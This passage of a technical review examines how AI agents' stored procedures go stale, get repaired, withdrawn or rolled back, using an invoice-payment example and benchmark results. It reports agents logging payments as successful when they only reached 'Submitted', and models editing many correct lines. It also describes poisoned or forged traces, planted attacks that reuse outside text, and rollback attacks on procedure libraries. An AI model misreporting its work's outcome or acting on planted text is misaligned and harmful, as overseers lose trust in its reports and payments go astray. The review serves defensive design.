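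| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 55.7% | 58.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.6% | 74.9% | 29.9% |

MiniMax-M2.5 left most of the outdated text in place, while GPT-5.4 found more of it but changed, on average, almost three times as many lines as were outdated. Some of the extra edits may have been harmless rewording, but each edit to a correct line puts untested text in place of text that earlier runs had tested. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best *F*₁ of the six models, at 69.7%.

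Finding the right files was part of the difficulty. On 20 of the hardest releases, Duan and colleagues told the agents which skill files contained outdated lines, and the average *F*₁ rose from 32.8% to 45.0%. Even then, the agents often failed to identify the outdated lines in those files.

Duan and colleagues knew that all 105 releases had made skills outdated, so the benchmark doesn't show how often releases do this. They also didn't run the updated skills on real tasks. Newer models may do better, but few companies will have such good information about a change. For example, the bank won't send the accounts department a list of every changed line in its payment software.

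Telling the agent about a change helps little if nobody updates the procedure. *Experience Rot* tested this with small calendar, task and mail services that accepted outdated requests without returning an error. When the documentation did not explain what a value meant, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 23% of tasks, compared with 63% for agents with no experience and 100% for those with valid experience. With complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 46% of tasks. Adding an update notice to the task and a version number to every tool description raised their success rate only to 50%.

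Putting the full documentation in the task message raised success to 99%, while putting it in the system prompt or the tool descriptions gave only about 55%. So when the bank announces a change that affects a payment, the company should put the new rule next to the request to pay Harrow, not only in the agent's general instructions.

This may also explain why outdated instructions sometimes do no harm. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, gave a small model, Qwen3 8B, a shopping procedure that picked the cheapest item in each category. In one task, a $5 discount made a different pair cheaper, at $7 instead of $8. The model chose the cheaper pair every time, with or without the procedure. None of the errors Cao predicted occurred in 32 runs. However, the prompts contained all the current facts, and the model only had to make one short decision, without operating a website.

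### Trial runs

A trial run can find an outdated assumption that nobody wrote down. If the invoice procedure never mentions pounds, SkillGuard may have no value to compare, but a trial on the new form will still show the wrong amount on the review page. A trial also tests the steps together, so it can find faults that appear only when one step uses another's result. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, simulated trial runs found every change without a false alarm. Fan and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit because it requires an environment where the whole skill can run.

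That requirement is often hard to meet. A full trial of the invoice procedure sends money, so a weekly trial would pay Harrow twice each week. The bank may offer a test site, but it could update that site earlier or later than the real one. Some conditions are hard to reproduce. A £1 test payment would not show whether the bank still holds large payments for a second employee to release. A trial also needs a reliable test of success, which many procedures lack. Huang and colleagues found steps for verifying results in only 35.2% of skills.

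Developers can test a procedure against an imitation of the outside service. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes tests with artificial data for cases where the real service is unavailable, expensive or unstable. These tests show whether a skill handles its inputs correctly and gives stable results. But an imitation based on the bank's March form will still accept pounds in June, so a procedure that now fails at the bank would still pass the test.

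The event that triggers the trial also matters. *AEVAL* (2026) describes a system that automatically tests a skill after every edit. This can catch an employee's mistake, but in June the bank changed its form and nobody edited the procedure, so no test would have started. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) proposes running the same tests again when the skill, the model or a tool's interface changes. The tests read their expected values from the live system, so ordinary changes in business data don't make them fail. The paper's experiments did not include a deliberate interface change, so it is unclear how much drift the tests would catch. There is even less evidence for robots and other physical agents. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of such agents, lists outdated skills among the problems that have had little systematic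 study.

A partial trial of the invoice procedure would find many faults without moving money. The day before a payment is due, the agent can fetch the invoice, match it to the purchase order, read the account number and enter the amount on the bank's real form. Software compares the amount on the review page with the invoice, and the agent cancels without submitting the payment. If the amounts differ, an employee has a day to correct the step. The agent should use a login that can prepare payments but not submit them.

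The partial trial can't test what happens after submission, such as a new rule for releasing payments. An occasional £1 transfer to another of the company's accounts would test submission and settlement, though not the hold on large amounts. The company can run the partial trial before each monthly payment and immediately after any notice from the bank. It can then reserve the expiry date for procedures that nobody has tested in the meantime.

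## Repair, withdrawal and return to an earlier version

On 1 August 2012 a routine that Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had stopped using nine years earlier started sending orders to the stock market. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how this happened. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US stock markets.)

The old routine, Power Peg, sent out small orders to fill a customer's larger one, and a counter stopped it when the larger order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and was switched on by the same flag, a yes-or-no setting. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When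 orders arrived with the flag set, seven servers ran the new code, and the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges (SEC, 2013).

Several simple measures would have prevented the loss or reduced it. A second person comparing the version on each server with the intended one would have found the missed server, but Knight had no written rule requiring such a review. If Knight had used a new flag instead of reusing the old one, the flag would not have started Power Peg. A test record tied to a version number would have shown that nobody had tested the routine since the 2005 change. The SEC also notes that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it, a check that works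 whatever the cause of the fault. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

Marking a stored procedure as withdrawn may not stop it from being used. If an employee withdraws version 1 of the invoice procedure, the search will no longer find it, but a scheduled job that opens the file directly will still run it. An agent that loaded the text a minute earlier still has it in its context window. The software that submits payments should therefore check the procedure's status just before each payment and refuse any version not on the current list. The company should never give a withdrawn procedure's name to a new one.

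### How withdrawal spreads

When a company discovers that a source is false, the lineage shows which procedures came from it. But a procedure may also have good sources, so the company has to decide which parts can stay.

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a program that makes this decision for beliefs, the truth maintenance system. It stores the reasons for each belief, called justifications. A justification has two lists, *I* and *O*. It is valid if the program currently accepts everything in *I* and nothing in *O*. The rule for a belief *b* is:

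accept *b* if at least one of its justifications (*I*, *O*) is valid.

When a belief changes, the program checks everything that depends on it. It marks a belief "out" when no valid justification is left, but keeps the belief and its reasons so that it can restore the belief if its support returns. Doyle notes in a later paper that the method is not limited to beliefs, so it can also cover the steps of a procedure.

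The invoice record cites two traces, from 3 March and 16 June. Suppose an investigator finds that somebody fabricated one of them.

| Part of the record | Justification | If the March trace is forged | If the June trace is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–3 | Either trace | Stays | Stays |
| Steps 4–5 (enter the amount, submit and check) | The June trace | Stays | Goes out |
| "The bank holds payments above £1,000" | Both traces together | Goes out | Goes out |

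The £1,000 limit is removed in both cases because it was a model's guess, based on comparing a payment that the bank held with one that it did not hold. If the June trace is forged, the procedure can no longer pay anyone, so software should block it from running. Whoever writes the replacement can still use the first three steps.

The *O* list handles exceptions. The justification for using Harrow's account number could list "the register marks the account as confirmed" in *I* and "Harrow disputes the account" in *O*. The number then stays in use until somebody records a dispute, and comes back into use when an employee settles it.

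Doyle's program also prevents beliefs from supporting each other in a circle, which matters for procedures that run often. In the forged email example, the agent pays the thief's account in April and May, and the traces of those payments contain the account number. If the library counted these traces as new support for the number, it would keep the number even after the email was withdrawn. But the agent took the number from the procedure, so the traces can't justify it. They are still evidence that the bank's form worked.

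The method works only if the justifications are complete. Because the language model read both traces together, the forged one may have influenced a step that seems to be based on the genuine one. After an attack, the company should suspend the whole procedure and have someone rebuild it from the genuine trace alone.

### Zep suspends first and repairs later

Zep's service is stricter than Doyle's program. When someone deletes a trace or an event, every procedure that cites it immediately becomes unavailable, even if the procedure has other sources. The service then schedules each procedure for repair, and a background job erases the deleted content. Chalef and colleagues start from the requirement that deleting a source also remove its effect.

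Zep's stricter rule interrupts more work than Doyle's. Suppose a procedure has five source traces, each of which could support it alone, and the company independently deletes each trace with a probability of 10% in a given year. Under Doyle's rule, the procedure is withdrawn only if all five traces are deleted, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Under Zep's rule, one deletion is enough, so the probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With a single source, both probabilities are 10%. Procedures with more sources are therefore interrupted more often under Zep's rule, and the disruption depends on how quickly the service can repair them.

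If a payment procedure has a forged source, a late payment to Harrow is a small harm worth accepting. Doyle's rule makes more sense for routine deletions, such as clearing out genuine traces after a year, provided that the procedure contains no personal data from those traces.

An employee who finds a forged trace can delete it, which suspends everything that cites it. But the bank or the police may need the trace as evidence, so the employee should first save a copy where the agent can't read it.

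In Zep, a recorded conflict hides a procedure from search, for example when the bank's form has changed from pounds to pence. A later compilation run gives the model the procedure and the new evidence so that it can repair the procedure. Zep admits all the related changes from a run or none of them, so a reviewer can't approve a new procedure for pence and accidentally leave the one for pounds in use. This could also delay a withdrawal, because if the new procedure fails a test, Zep rejects the whole group of changes, apparently including the record of the conflict.

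### How repairs do damage

A monitor such as SkillGuard can identify which contract failed, but an editor who focuses on the latest failure can easily break something else. In *SKILL-KD*, Shi, Dou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in libraries of written rules that a model edits repeatedly. A weak model attempts a task. If it fails, a stronger model attempts the same task, and an editing model compares the two traces and proposes a change to the rules. The weak model then retries the task, and the change stays in the library only if the retry succeeds. The editing model can make up to three proposals per task.

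Edits that each fixed a real failure could still make the library worse. Shi and colleagues call this "skill drift", although the outside world has not changed, and describe three forms.

| Form | Example from the experiments | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific: each edit bends a rule towards the latest case | A rule for reading numbers first kept units such as "mg", then dropped units that the question already stated | One employee changes "pounds" to "pence" for one bank, and another changes it back for a second bank |
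| Bloat: correct but narrow rules pile up | 50 spreadsheet rules, some tied to particular cells such as P6:Q6 | A separate line for each supplier's download button |
| Destructive update: an edit overwrites older knowledge | A general instruction to write executable code weakened a rule for calculating tiered bonuses | "Submit the payment" replaces the instruction to wait until the bank lists it as settled |

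Their remedy is an edit history that stores the reason for each change and a link to the traces behind it. The editing model can open those traces before it adds, changes or deletes a rule. In the units example, it found the earlier cases and wrote two stable rules, one for units and symbols that the question states and another for currency symbols in the document. For spreadsheets, it ended up with six rules and 522 words instead of 50 rules and 2,930 words.

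Removing the edit history lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 66.8 to 58.7, with Qwen3.5-4B as the weak model. Most of the loss came from spreadsheet tasks, which fell from 24.3 to 14.6, and mathematics, which fell from 54.8 to 27.4. Search questions stayed at 79.2. Bloat can't explain the drop in mathematics, because the library had five rules without the history and four with it. With so few rules, one bad edit may have caused most of that drop. Each score comes from a single run, and the mathematics test has only 124 problems, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

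The retry in this system tests only the task that has just failed. The editor can read the earlier cases through linked traces, but nobody reruns them. The accounts department could rerun them using the partial trial, which stops before submission. After an edit to the step that enters the amount, the department would try one invoice on each bank form that the procedure covers. That would expose the switch between pounds and pence before an agent sent any money.

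Fang and colleagues compared three ways of updating a procedural memory after every few tasks:

- add every run
- add only the successful runs
- when a replay fails, combine the failed trace with the stored procedure and rewrite it.

Rewriting worked best. By the last group of tasks it was 0.7 points ahead of the next-best method and had cut 14 steps. But the method rewrites the procedure in place, which is just how a destructive update happens, and unless the system keeps a copy, there is nothing to return to.

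*Memp* also claims to deprecate procedures, and its general update formula includes a deletion term, but none of the three tested methods removes a procedure because it has become outdated. The experiment therefore does not show when an agent should stop repairing a procedure and withdraw it.

### Cleaning a whole library

SkillOps maintains the library itself. It scores each skill on five measures: how often recent tasks used it successfully, whether it duplicates another, whether its output fits the skills that use it, how often it fails, and whether it has a validator. It then applies simple rules, mostly without a language model.

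| Action | What the released program does |
|---|---|
| Merge | Keeps the more useful of two skills with identical text |
| Repair | Copies missing scripts or reference files from a duplicate |
| Retire | Removes a duplicate that agents rarely use successfully |
| Add a validator | Copies a checklist from a matching skill |
| Add an adapter | Inserts a format conversion between two skills that do not fit together |

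These rules can repair a damaged copy when an intact one exists, but they can't detect that a bank has changed its form. The program would keep both the pounds and pence versions of the invoice procedure because their texts differ. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss skills that have the same meaning but different wording.

The retirement rule is at least cautious, because it removes a skill only if another can take its place. By contrast, Zep's scheduled maintenance can retire a procedure with one supporting attempt family because agents do not use it. In an accounts office, that could remove the year-end closing procedure a few months before anyone needs it.

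SkillOps can also pass suspicion from one skill to another. If skill *s* uses the output of other skills, its risk score becomes

*R*(*s*) = (1 − *α*) · *R*_own(*s*) + *α* · (the highest risk among those skills)

where *α* is between 0 and 1. Suppose *α* is 0.5, the invoice procedure has a risk of its own of 0.1, and it relies on a procedure for reading the supplier register, which has a score of 0.8. The invoice procedure's score rises to 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. That could trigger an extra check without withdrawing the procedure. The idea made almost no difference in the experiments, where removing it lowered success from 79.5% to 79.0%. Song and colleagues explain that the planner ignored validators when choosing skills.

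Song and colleagues tested the maintenance by giving seven kinds of agent a library of 200 skills, with and without cleaning. The gains ranged from nothing to 2.9 percentage points, and the largest took one agent from 38.2% to 41.1%. However, they built libraries of this size entirely from curated skills and planted defects only in larger libraries, so this test shows little about how well the program repairs a neglected library.

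As a complete agent, SkillOps scored 79.5%, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative. With 2,000 skills, many of them deliberately damaged, it scored 80.5%, while no other agent scored above 49.4%. According to the main text, the damaged share rose with library size from 15% to 90%, but according to the appendix it was 50% for every library of 500 or more skills. The comparison was uneven because SkillOps received structured details of each task and the other agents did not. In a smaller test of 185 tasks with 200 skills, SkillOps and a planner based on GPT-4o-mini both scored 79.5% when both had the details. When neither had them, SkillOps scored 77.3% and the planner scored 70.8%.

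The scores measure whether a plan exactly matched a reference plan, so they don't show whether a repaired skill would work when an agent ran it. One cleaning pass over 2,000 skills costs about $0.0026. A company could reasonably use the cleaning to remove exact duplicates and list missing checks, and leave changes to payment steps to an employee.

### Going back to an earlier version

If version 2 of the invoice procedure starts to fail, restoring version 1 would be unsafe. Version 1 paid Harrow in March using the bank's old form, but on the new form it would again send £41.80 for an invoice of £4,180. Knight had a similar problem when its eighth server kept old code by accident. That code failed because Knight had since changed the program around it.

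Restoring the whole record can cause further harm. The March record lacks the warning that the bank may hold a payment for a second employee, and it may include an approval that the finance manager has since withdrawn. The company should restore only the steps it needs, keep the newer warnings and look up the approval again.

When a reviewer restores an old procedure in Zep, the service creates a new version and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Restoring version 1 would therefore create version 3 with the old text. The new number marks this as a new decision made under new conditions, and keeps version 3's results separate from the March results. Version 3 should pass a trial on the current form before an agent uses it for a payment.

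An attacker may also want the agent to return to an earlier version. Ding and colleagues list rollback among the new points of attack in agents that keep state. Since the signature on version 1 is still valid, the attacker can serve the old file again.

The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software updates, protects against this. Alongside the files it distributes, a library that follows the framework publishes four kinds of signed metadata:

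- Root metadata lists the keys that may sign everything else.
- Targets metadata lists the available files with their hashes.
- Snapshot metadata gives the current version number of each targets list, so that nobody can mix old and new lists.
- Timestamp metadata identifies the current snapshot and expires soon after publication.

All four have a version number and an expiry date. For new metadata with version number *v*_new, the receiving software applies a rule that amounts to this:

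accept if the signature is valid, *v*_new ≥ *v*_stored, and the expiry date has not passed

where *v*_stored is the highest version number the software has accepted so far.

Suppose an attacker controls the connection between the accounts agent and the company's procedure library, but has no signing keys. The attacker offers version 1 of the invoice procedure. Its hash does not match the current list, so the software rejects it. The attacker then offers the old list from March as well, but the software has stored a higher version number and rejects that too. Finally, the attacker blocks all new metadata to hide the company's withdrawal of version 2. The timestamp soon expires, and the software stops running procedures until it receives a new one.

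The expiry date limits how long a withdrawn procedure can stay in use on a machine that has lost contact with the library. A limit of 24 hours would be far too long for a fault like Knight's, which did its damage in 45 minutes. For payments, the software could require a timestamp less than five minutes old. Payments would then stop whenever the library is offline, so the company would need people who can pay urgent invoices by hand.

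A company that wants the old steps back publishes them under a higher version number, as Zep does. The framework also covers some cases of stolen keys. A thief with the right keys could publish metadata with a very high version number, which would make the software reject every genuine update afterwards. To recover, the company replaces the stolen keys through the root metadata, and the software discards its stored version numbers for the affected files. These measures don't test whether a procedure suits the bank's current form.

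### What restoring a procedure cannot undo

Restoring a procedure changes only future payments. To find past payments that need correcting, the company must know which version made each one. Ding and colleagues argue that outside commitments must remain traceable to the stored state that authorized them. The accounts office's ledger should therefore store the procedure's version number next to the bank reference. An employee who withdraws version 1 can then list every payment it made.

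Each mistake needs its own remedy. If the agent sent £41.80 for the £4,180 invoice, the company still owes Harrow £4,138.20. The repaired procedure will not pay this balance, because the ledger shows the invoice as paid. An employee first has to correct the ledger, and the balance needs its own approval and idempotency key. If the agent paid an invoice twice, Harrow can return the money or deduct it from the next bill. If the money went to a thief, the company can ask the bank to recall it, but the thief may already have withdrawn it.

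If the company withdraws the procedure during a run and the agent has not yet submitted the payment, software should stop the run. If the agent has already submitted it, the software should let the agent record the reference in the ledger and then hand the case to an employee. Stopping the run at that point would leave the payment at the bank with no reference in the ledger, and somebody might pay the invoice again.

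The employee also has to correct the old results. The log may still list the £41.80 payment as a success, and a later compilation could rebuild the faulty procedure from that trace.

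## Whether checked procedures beat keeping only raw records

After a year of paying invoices, the accounts agent has a few dozen traces. The company can have software distil the verified traces into a procedure and record its conditions, evidence and origin, and the rules for withdrawing it. Or the company can keep only the traces. For each new invoice, the agent would then look up a few similar payments, work out from them how to pay this one, and discard the guidance afterwards.

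Zep's service uses checked procedures, while Wang and colleagues argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* for keeping only raw records. Each paper reports good results for its own method, but the results conflict less than they seem to because the baselines differed. Chalef and colleagues compared checked procedures with no memory, and Wang and colleagues compared raw records with stored rules that had undergone few checks.

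### Zep's tests

Chalef and colleagues had weaker models repeat a strong model's tasks with and without its compiled procedures, on EnterpriseOps-Gym and two other benchmarks. The strong model was Claude Opus 5.5. The weaker, cheaper models were GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each run at two or three levels of reasoning effort. The procedures raised the pass rate in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

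| Benchmark | Tasks | Without procedures | With procedures | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (customer service at a simulated bank) | 97 | 13.1–46.4% | 21.6–52.8% | 57.2% |
| AppWorld | 147 | 68.5–92.7% | 87.3–98.0% | 97.3% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 625 | 27.7–49.9% | 37.9–58.3% | 52.8% |

Most of the gain came from tasks the teacher had solved. In the simulated bank, tasks the teacher passed in all four attempts improved by 17.0 points, compared with 0.6 for tasks it never passed. The procedures also came with a longer prompt and an extra tool, but these were the same for every task, so they can't easily explain the difference. The content of the procedures probably produced most of the gain.

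Some of that content may have been closer to an answer than a method. AppWorld's tasks come in groups of three variants with different values, like three invoices from one supplier. When a procedure cited the teacher's run on the same variant, the cheaper models gained 5.9 to 22.2 points. When it cited only runs on the other variants in the group, their scores changed by −1.4 to +2.1 points, apart from one gain of 9.0. The bank procedures also included the names of hidden tools, which an agent without the procedures had to find in a knowledge base. The experiment doesn't separate the value of those names from that of the steps.

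The evidence is thinner for new tasks, which matter most to a user such as an accounts department. In ALFWorld, learning from its own runs raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B in rooms it had not seen. The rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% when the prompt always showed the same worked example, and from 74.6% to 82.8% when the example matched the type of task. In an earlier experiment with 152 new office tasks, four comparisons showed gains of 3.9 to 5.3 points, and the rest showed no clear effect.

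The paper is a preprint from the company that sells the service. Its largest gap for comparing procedures with raw records is that it didn't test a cheaper model with access to the teacher's raw traces. With a successful run to read, that model might have done just as well without a compiler.

### Procedures with and without experience behind them

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much procedures written by people can help. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, these curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In finance and economics, the rate rose from 19.1% to 33.3%. These averages probably overstate how much skills help in general, because each task came with skills chosen for it, and the maintainers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues also report that in an earlier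 version of the benchmark, curated skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks, by 39.3 percentage points in the worst case.

Skills that agents wrote for themselves did much worse than in that earlier version, where they lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points on average. With Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pass rate was 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills. But the agents wrote these skills before attempting the task, as if the accounts agent had to write its invoice procedure before it had ever opened the bank's website. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to skills that the agent never found when it came to the task, effort that went into writing skills instead of solving the task, and instructions that were confidently wrong. The result is a good reason to require evidence from real runs, but we can infer little from it about procedures that have such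 evidence.

A deployed agent also has to pick from whatever its library contains. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes to test this, with and without memory from earlier work, but has so far described only the test's design.

### How a deleted error comes back

Suppose the invoice procedure says that a payment is finished when the page displays "Submitted". The agent follows it for three months and stops at that message every time. If an employee then deletes the procedure, the remaining traces all end at "Submitted", so the next summary may well contain the same rule.

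Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. A faulty abstraction (their word for any stored rule, summary or skill) shapes a run, and a later abstraction of that run contains the fault again. This differs from experience-following, in which an agent copies an error that is still in its memory. They split the probability that a faulty rule returns in this way into three factors:

*q* · *α* · *η*

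- *q* is the probability that the traces behind a new rule include one from a run that had a faulty rule in its context.
- *α* is the probability that the new rule is then faulty as well.
- *η* is the probability that the library admits such a rule.

With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, each new summary has a 10% chance of bringing back a faulty rule, and ten independent summaries have a 65% chance. An admission check that cuts *η* to 0.05 reduces the ten-summary chance to about 10%. Lineage can lower *q*, because a company that knows which runs used the faulty procedure can keep their traces out of the next summary. The formula therefore supports checking procedures as much as it supports not storing them, and Wang and colleagues accept that maintenance can lower each factor.

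Their evidence that the loop occurs is suggestive. They flagged a rule if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. Hard tasks could explain some of this, since they would lower the scores of both the old rule and its descendants. The paper also doesn't report how many rules were in each group.

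### Raw records with temporary guidance

Anti-Persistence, the design that Wang and colleagues propose, sets *η* to zero by never storing a rule. It keeps each trace with its outcome and handles a new task in one of four ways:

- give the agent similar past runs as they are
- extract patterns of action from successful runs
- write a plan based on successful runs
- write warnings based on failed runs.

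The last three need an extra call to a language model, and the program deletes the resulting text when the task ends. To choose among the four, it looks up to ten similar past tasks and gives each method the score

average reward + 0.5 · √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of past tasks it found and *n* is how many of them used that method. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the method needed the extra call. The second term favours methods that the agent has rarely tried.

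Suppose that, of ten similar payments, five used past runs directly, with an average reward of 0.80, and two used warnings, with an average of 0.65. The scores are 1.14 and 1.19, so the program chooses the warnings, although they have done worse so far. This is a sensible way to learn in a simulated household, but with payments the company would be experimenting with real money.

The tests ran three open-weight models in ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop and the simulated laboratory ScienceWorld. Each agent learned from 50 training tasks in each of ten rounds, then attempted tasks it had not trained on.

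| What the agent kept | Average success | Average model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% | 9.3 |
| Traces only | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Stored rules only | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Traces and stored rules | 49.3% | 9.5 |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. A more direct test kept the guidance step and changed only whether the program stored the step's output for later tasks. Discarding the output was better in all four settings. The difference was 28.0 points for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld (54.7% against 26.7%) but only 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on that benchmark.

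Plain traces have a narrow lead, needing fewer calls in five of the nine combinations. Some low counts for other methods may come from agents that gave up early. The counts also ignore the length of each call, and raw traces are long.

The accounts agent would still face the problems of a stored procedure if it kept only traces. The benchmarks report true outcomes, but the agent's log may list a payment as successful because the page showed "Submitted". If the trace of 3 March contains the thief's account number, the agent can copy it from there. Drift also remains a problem because the program gives recent results more weight when it chooses a method but not when it chooses traces. Suppose the store holds 40 payments made on the bank's old form and two on the new one, all equally similar to the request. If the program picks five at random, there is a 77% chance that none of them used the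 new form.

The company also loses the chance to inspect the instructions beforehand, because temporary guidance doesn't exist until the run begins. An employee can read, sign and test a stored procedure the day before a payment.

### What the losing libraries lacked

Of the systems that Wang and colleagues compared with theirs, AutoRefine comes closest to having rules for withdrawal. In their version of it, a model extracts skills from up to four successful and four failed runs after each round. The new skills go straight into the library. Every second round, the program deletes the bottom fifth of the skills that agents have used at least three times, ranked by

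(successes / uses) · ln(1 + uses)

A skill that succeeded in 50 of 100 uses scores 2.31, and one that succeeded in all five uses scores 1.79, so the formula can keep a frequently used skill that fails half the time. AutoRefine has no curator like Zep's to check each claim against its evidence, and it doesn't set aside traces from runs that used a deleted skill. It averaged 46.7%, less than the unmaintained store of rules, but it also searches and writes skills differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of its maintenance.

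In a side test, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new skill before it entered the library, and success in WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. Anti-Persistence still did better, at 56.0%, and adding the approved skills to it lowered its score to 44.0%. This is the paper's best evidence against storing even filtered procedures. But only one model judged the skills, the added skills never changed afterwards, and the paper reports no uncertainty for these figures.

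Skill-Pro offers a comparison in the other direction, testing its skills against retrieval of raw past runs in Mastermind, a code-breaking game. Using the small model Gemma-2-9B, Mi and colleagues found an average score of 0.521 with raw runs and 0.606 with skills. Without the gate that decides which new skills enter the library, the skills' score fell to 0.453, below the score for raw runs. The standard deviations, between 0.17 and 0.24, are larger than these gaps, and plain retrieval also lacks the temporary guidance of Anti-Persistence. Even so, this is the closest the three papers come to a direct answer, and it suggests that the check matters more than whether the agent stores procedures.

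Neither side has tested its method against the other's. A fair experiment would start with one set of verified traces and compare four groups of agents: one given nothing, one given the raw traces, one given temporary guidance, and one given procedures that had passed Zep's checks. The experimenters would then change a form, forge a trace, and count both wrong actions and completed tasks.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* describes a compromise in which the agent keeps its skills but rewrites them for each request. Rewriting recovered much of the performance that agents lost in realistic settings, as long as the stored skills were reasonably relevant and sound. With retrieval and rewriting, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 57.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. For payments, the agent could adapt the steps this way while the software that sends the money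 kept its fixed checks.

### Which rules have been tested alone

A complete system can do well even if half its rules are useless, so researchers measure what one rule contributes by running an ablation, in which they remove or replace that rule and leave the rest alone. They have tested several of the rules for stored procedures in roughly this way.

| Rule | Test | Without the rule | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
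| Save only runs that match a known answer | Xiong and colleagues, medical records | 13.04% | 38.86% |
| A model reviews each new skill | Wang and colleagues, WebShop | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| A new skill must do well on past runs | Mi and colleagues, Mastermind | 0.453 | 0.606 |
| Remove the lowest-scoring skills, not the oldest | Mi and colleagues, Mastermind | 0.439 | 0.606 |
| Keep the reason and source traces for each edit | Shi and colleagues, five benchmarks | 58.7 | 66.8 |
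| Block sensitive actions that rely on outside text | Ouyang and Hou, six planted attacks | 6 succeeded | 0 succeeded |

The first row comes closest to testing the evidence requirement, but those agents stored complete outputs, not procedures. Skill-Pro's gate doesn't check who confirmed the rewards in past runs or where the new text came from. The last two rows cover provenance, one as an aid to editing and the other as a defence against attack, but neither shows whether provenance makes an ordinary procedure more likely to work.

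The table has no row for preconditions. Mi and colleagues kept the activation condition in every version of Skill-Pro that used skills, so their results don't isolate its effect. Chalef and colleagues tested Zep's procedures as a whole, so their gains can't be divided among verified evidence, preconditions and citations. The case for recording a precondition, such as that an invoice must be open, rests on the consequences of not checking it, which are clear without a benchmark. It is less clear whether the citations behind each field are worth keeping.

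### What the checks cost

Procedures can save tokens during a run. In Zep's simulated bank, the number of tokens per passed task fell by 7.0 to 44.6%. In AppWorld, where tasks are shorter, it rose in seven of nine comparisons, by up to 43.5%. The AppWorld agent's prompt listed all 62 procedures, which added about 2,300 tokens to every model call. Zep's customers use a search instead, which should add fewer tokens, but the experiment did not measure how many. In Skill-Pro's tests, skills added 273 tokens to each step, compared with 2,698 for raw runs.

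Zep's figures leave out the tokens that the teacher and the compiler used. If creating and checking a procedure takes *F* tokens and each replay saves *s*, the procedure breaks even after *F*/*s* replays. With invented values of 600,000 for *F* and 50,000 for *s*, that takes twelve payments, or a year of monthly invoices from Harrow, but the bank changed its form after three months. A procedure for a rare task may never save as many tokens as it used, though it may still prevent an expensive mistake.

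Procedures had a mixed effect on speed. With them, GPT-6 Luna at low effort took 69 seconds instead of 53 for a passed banking task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at maximum effort took 66 seconds instead of 104 for an AppWorld task. Chalef and colleagues draw no conclusion from these times because network delays and record-keeping affected them. A few seconds don't matter for an invoice due in thirty days, but waiting for a person to approve a procedure does, so Zep admits procedures automatically unless a customer chooses manual approval.

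None of the three papers counts wrongly refused replays, in which a check stops a run that would have succeeded. Skill-Pro's gate turned away about 40% of new skills, but nobody tested how many of those would have helped. A company can still estimate how many refusals it should tolerate. Let *b* be the share of runs that would go wrong, *c* the share of those that the checks catch, and *H* the extra cost of a wrong run compared with a refused one. Let *r* be the share of good runs that the checks refuse, and *D* the cost of each such refusal. The checks are worth having if

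*b* · *c* · *H* > (1 − *b*) · *r* · *D*

Suppose 2% of 1,000 payments would go wrong, the checks catch 90% of these, and each refusal costs £5 of an employee's time. If a wrong payment costs £1,000 more than a refused one, the checks save £18,000. Refusing every good payment as well would cost only £4,900, so even very strict checks would save money. If the procedure instead formats a sales report, and a mistake costs only £10 more than a refusal, the same checks save £180 and lose money overall if they refuse more than 3.7% of good runs.
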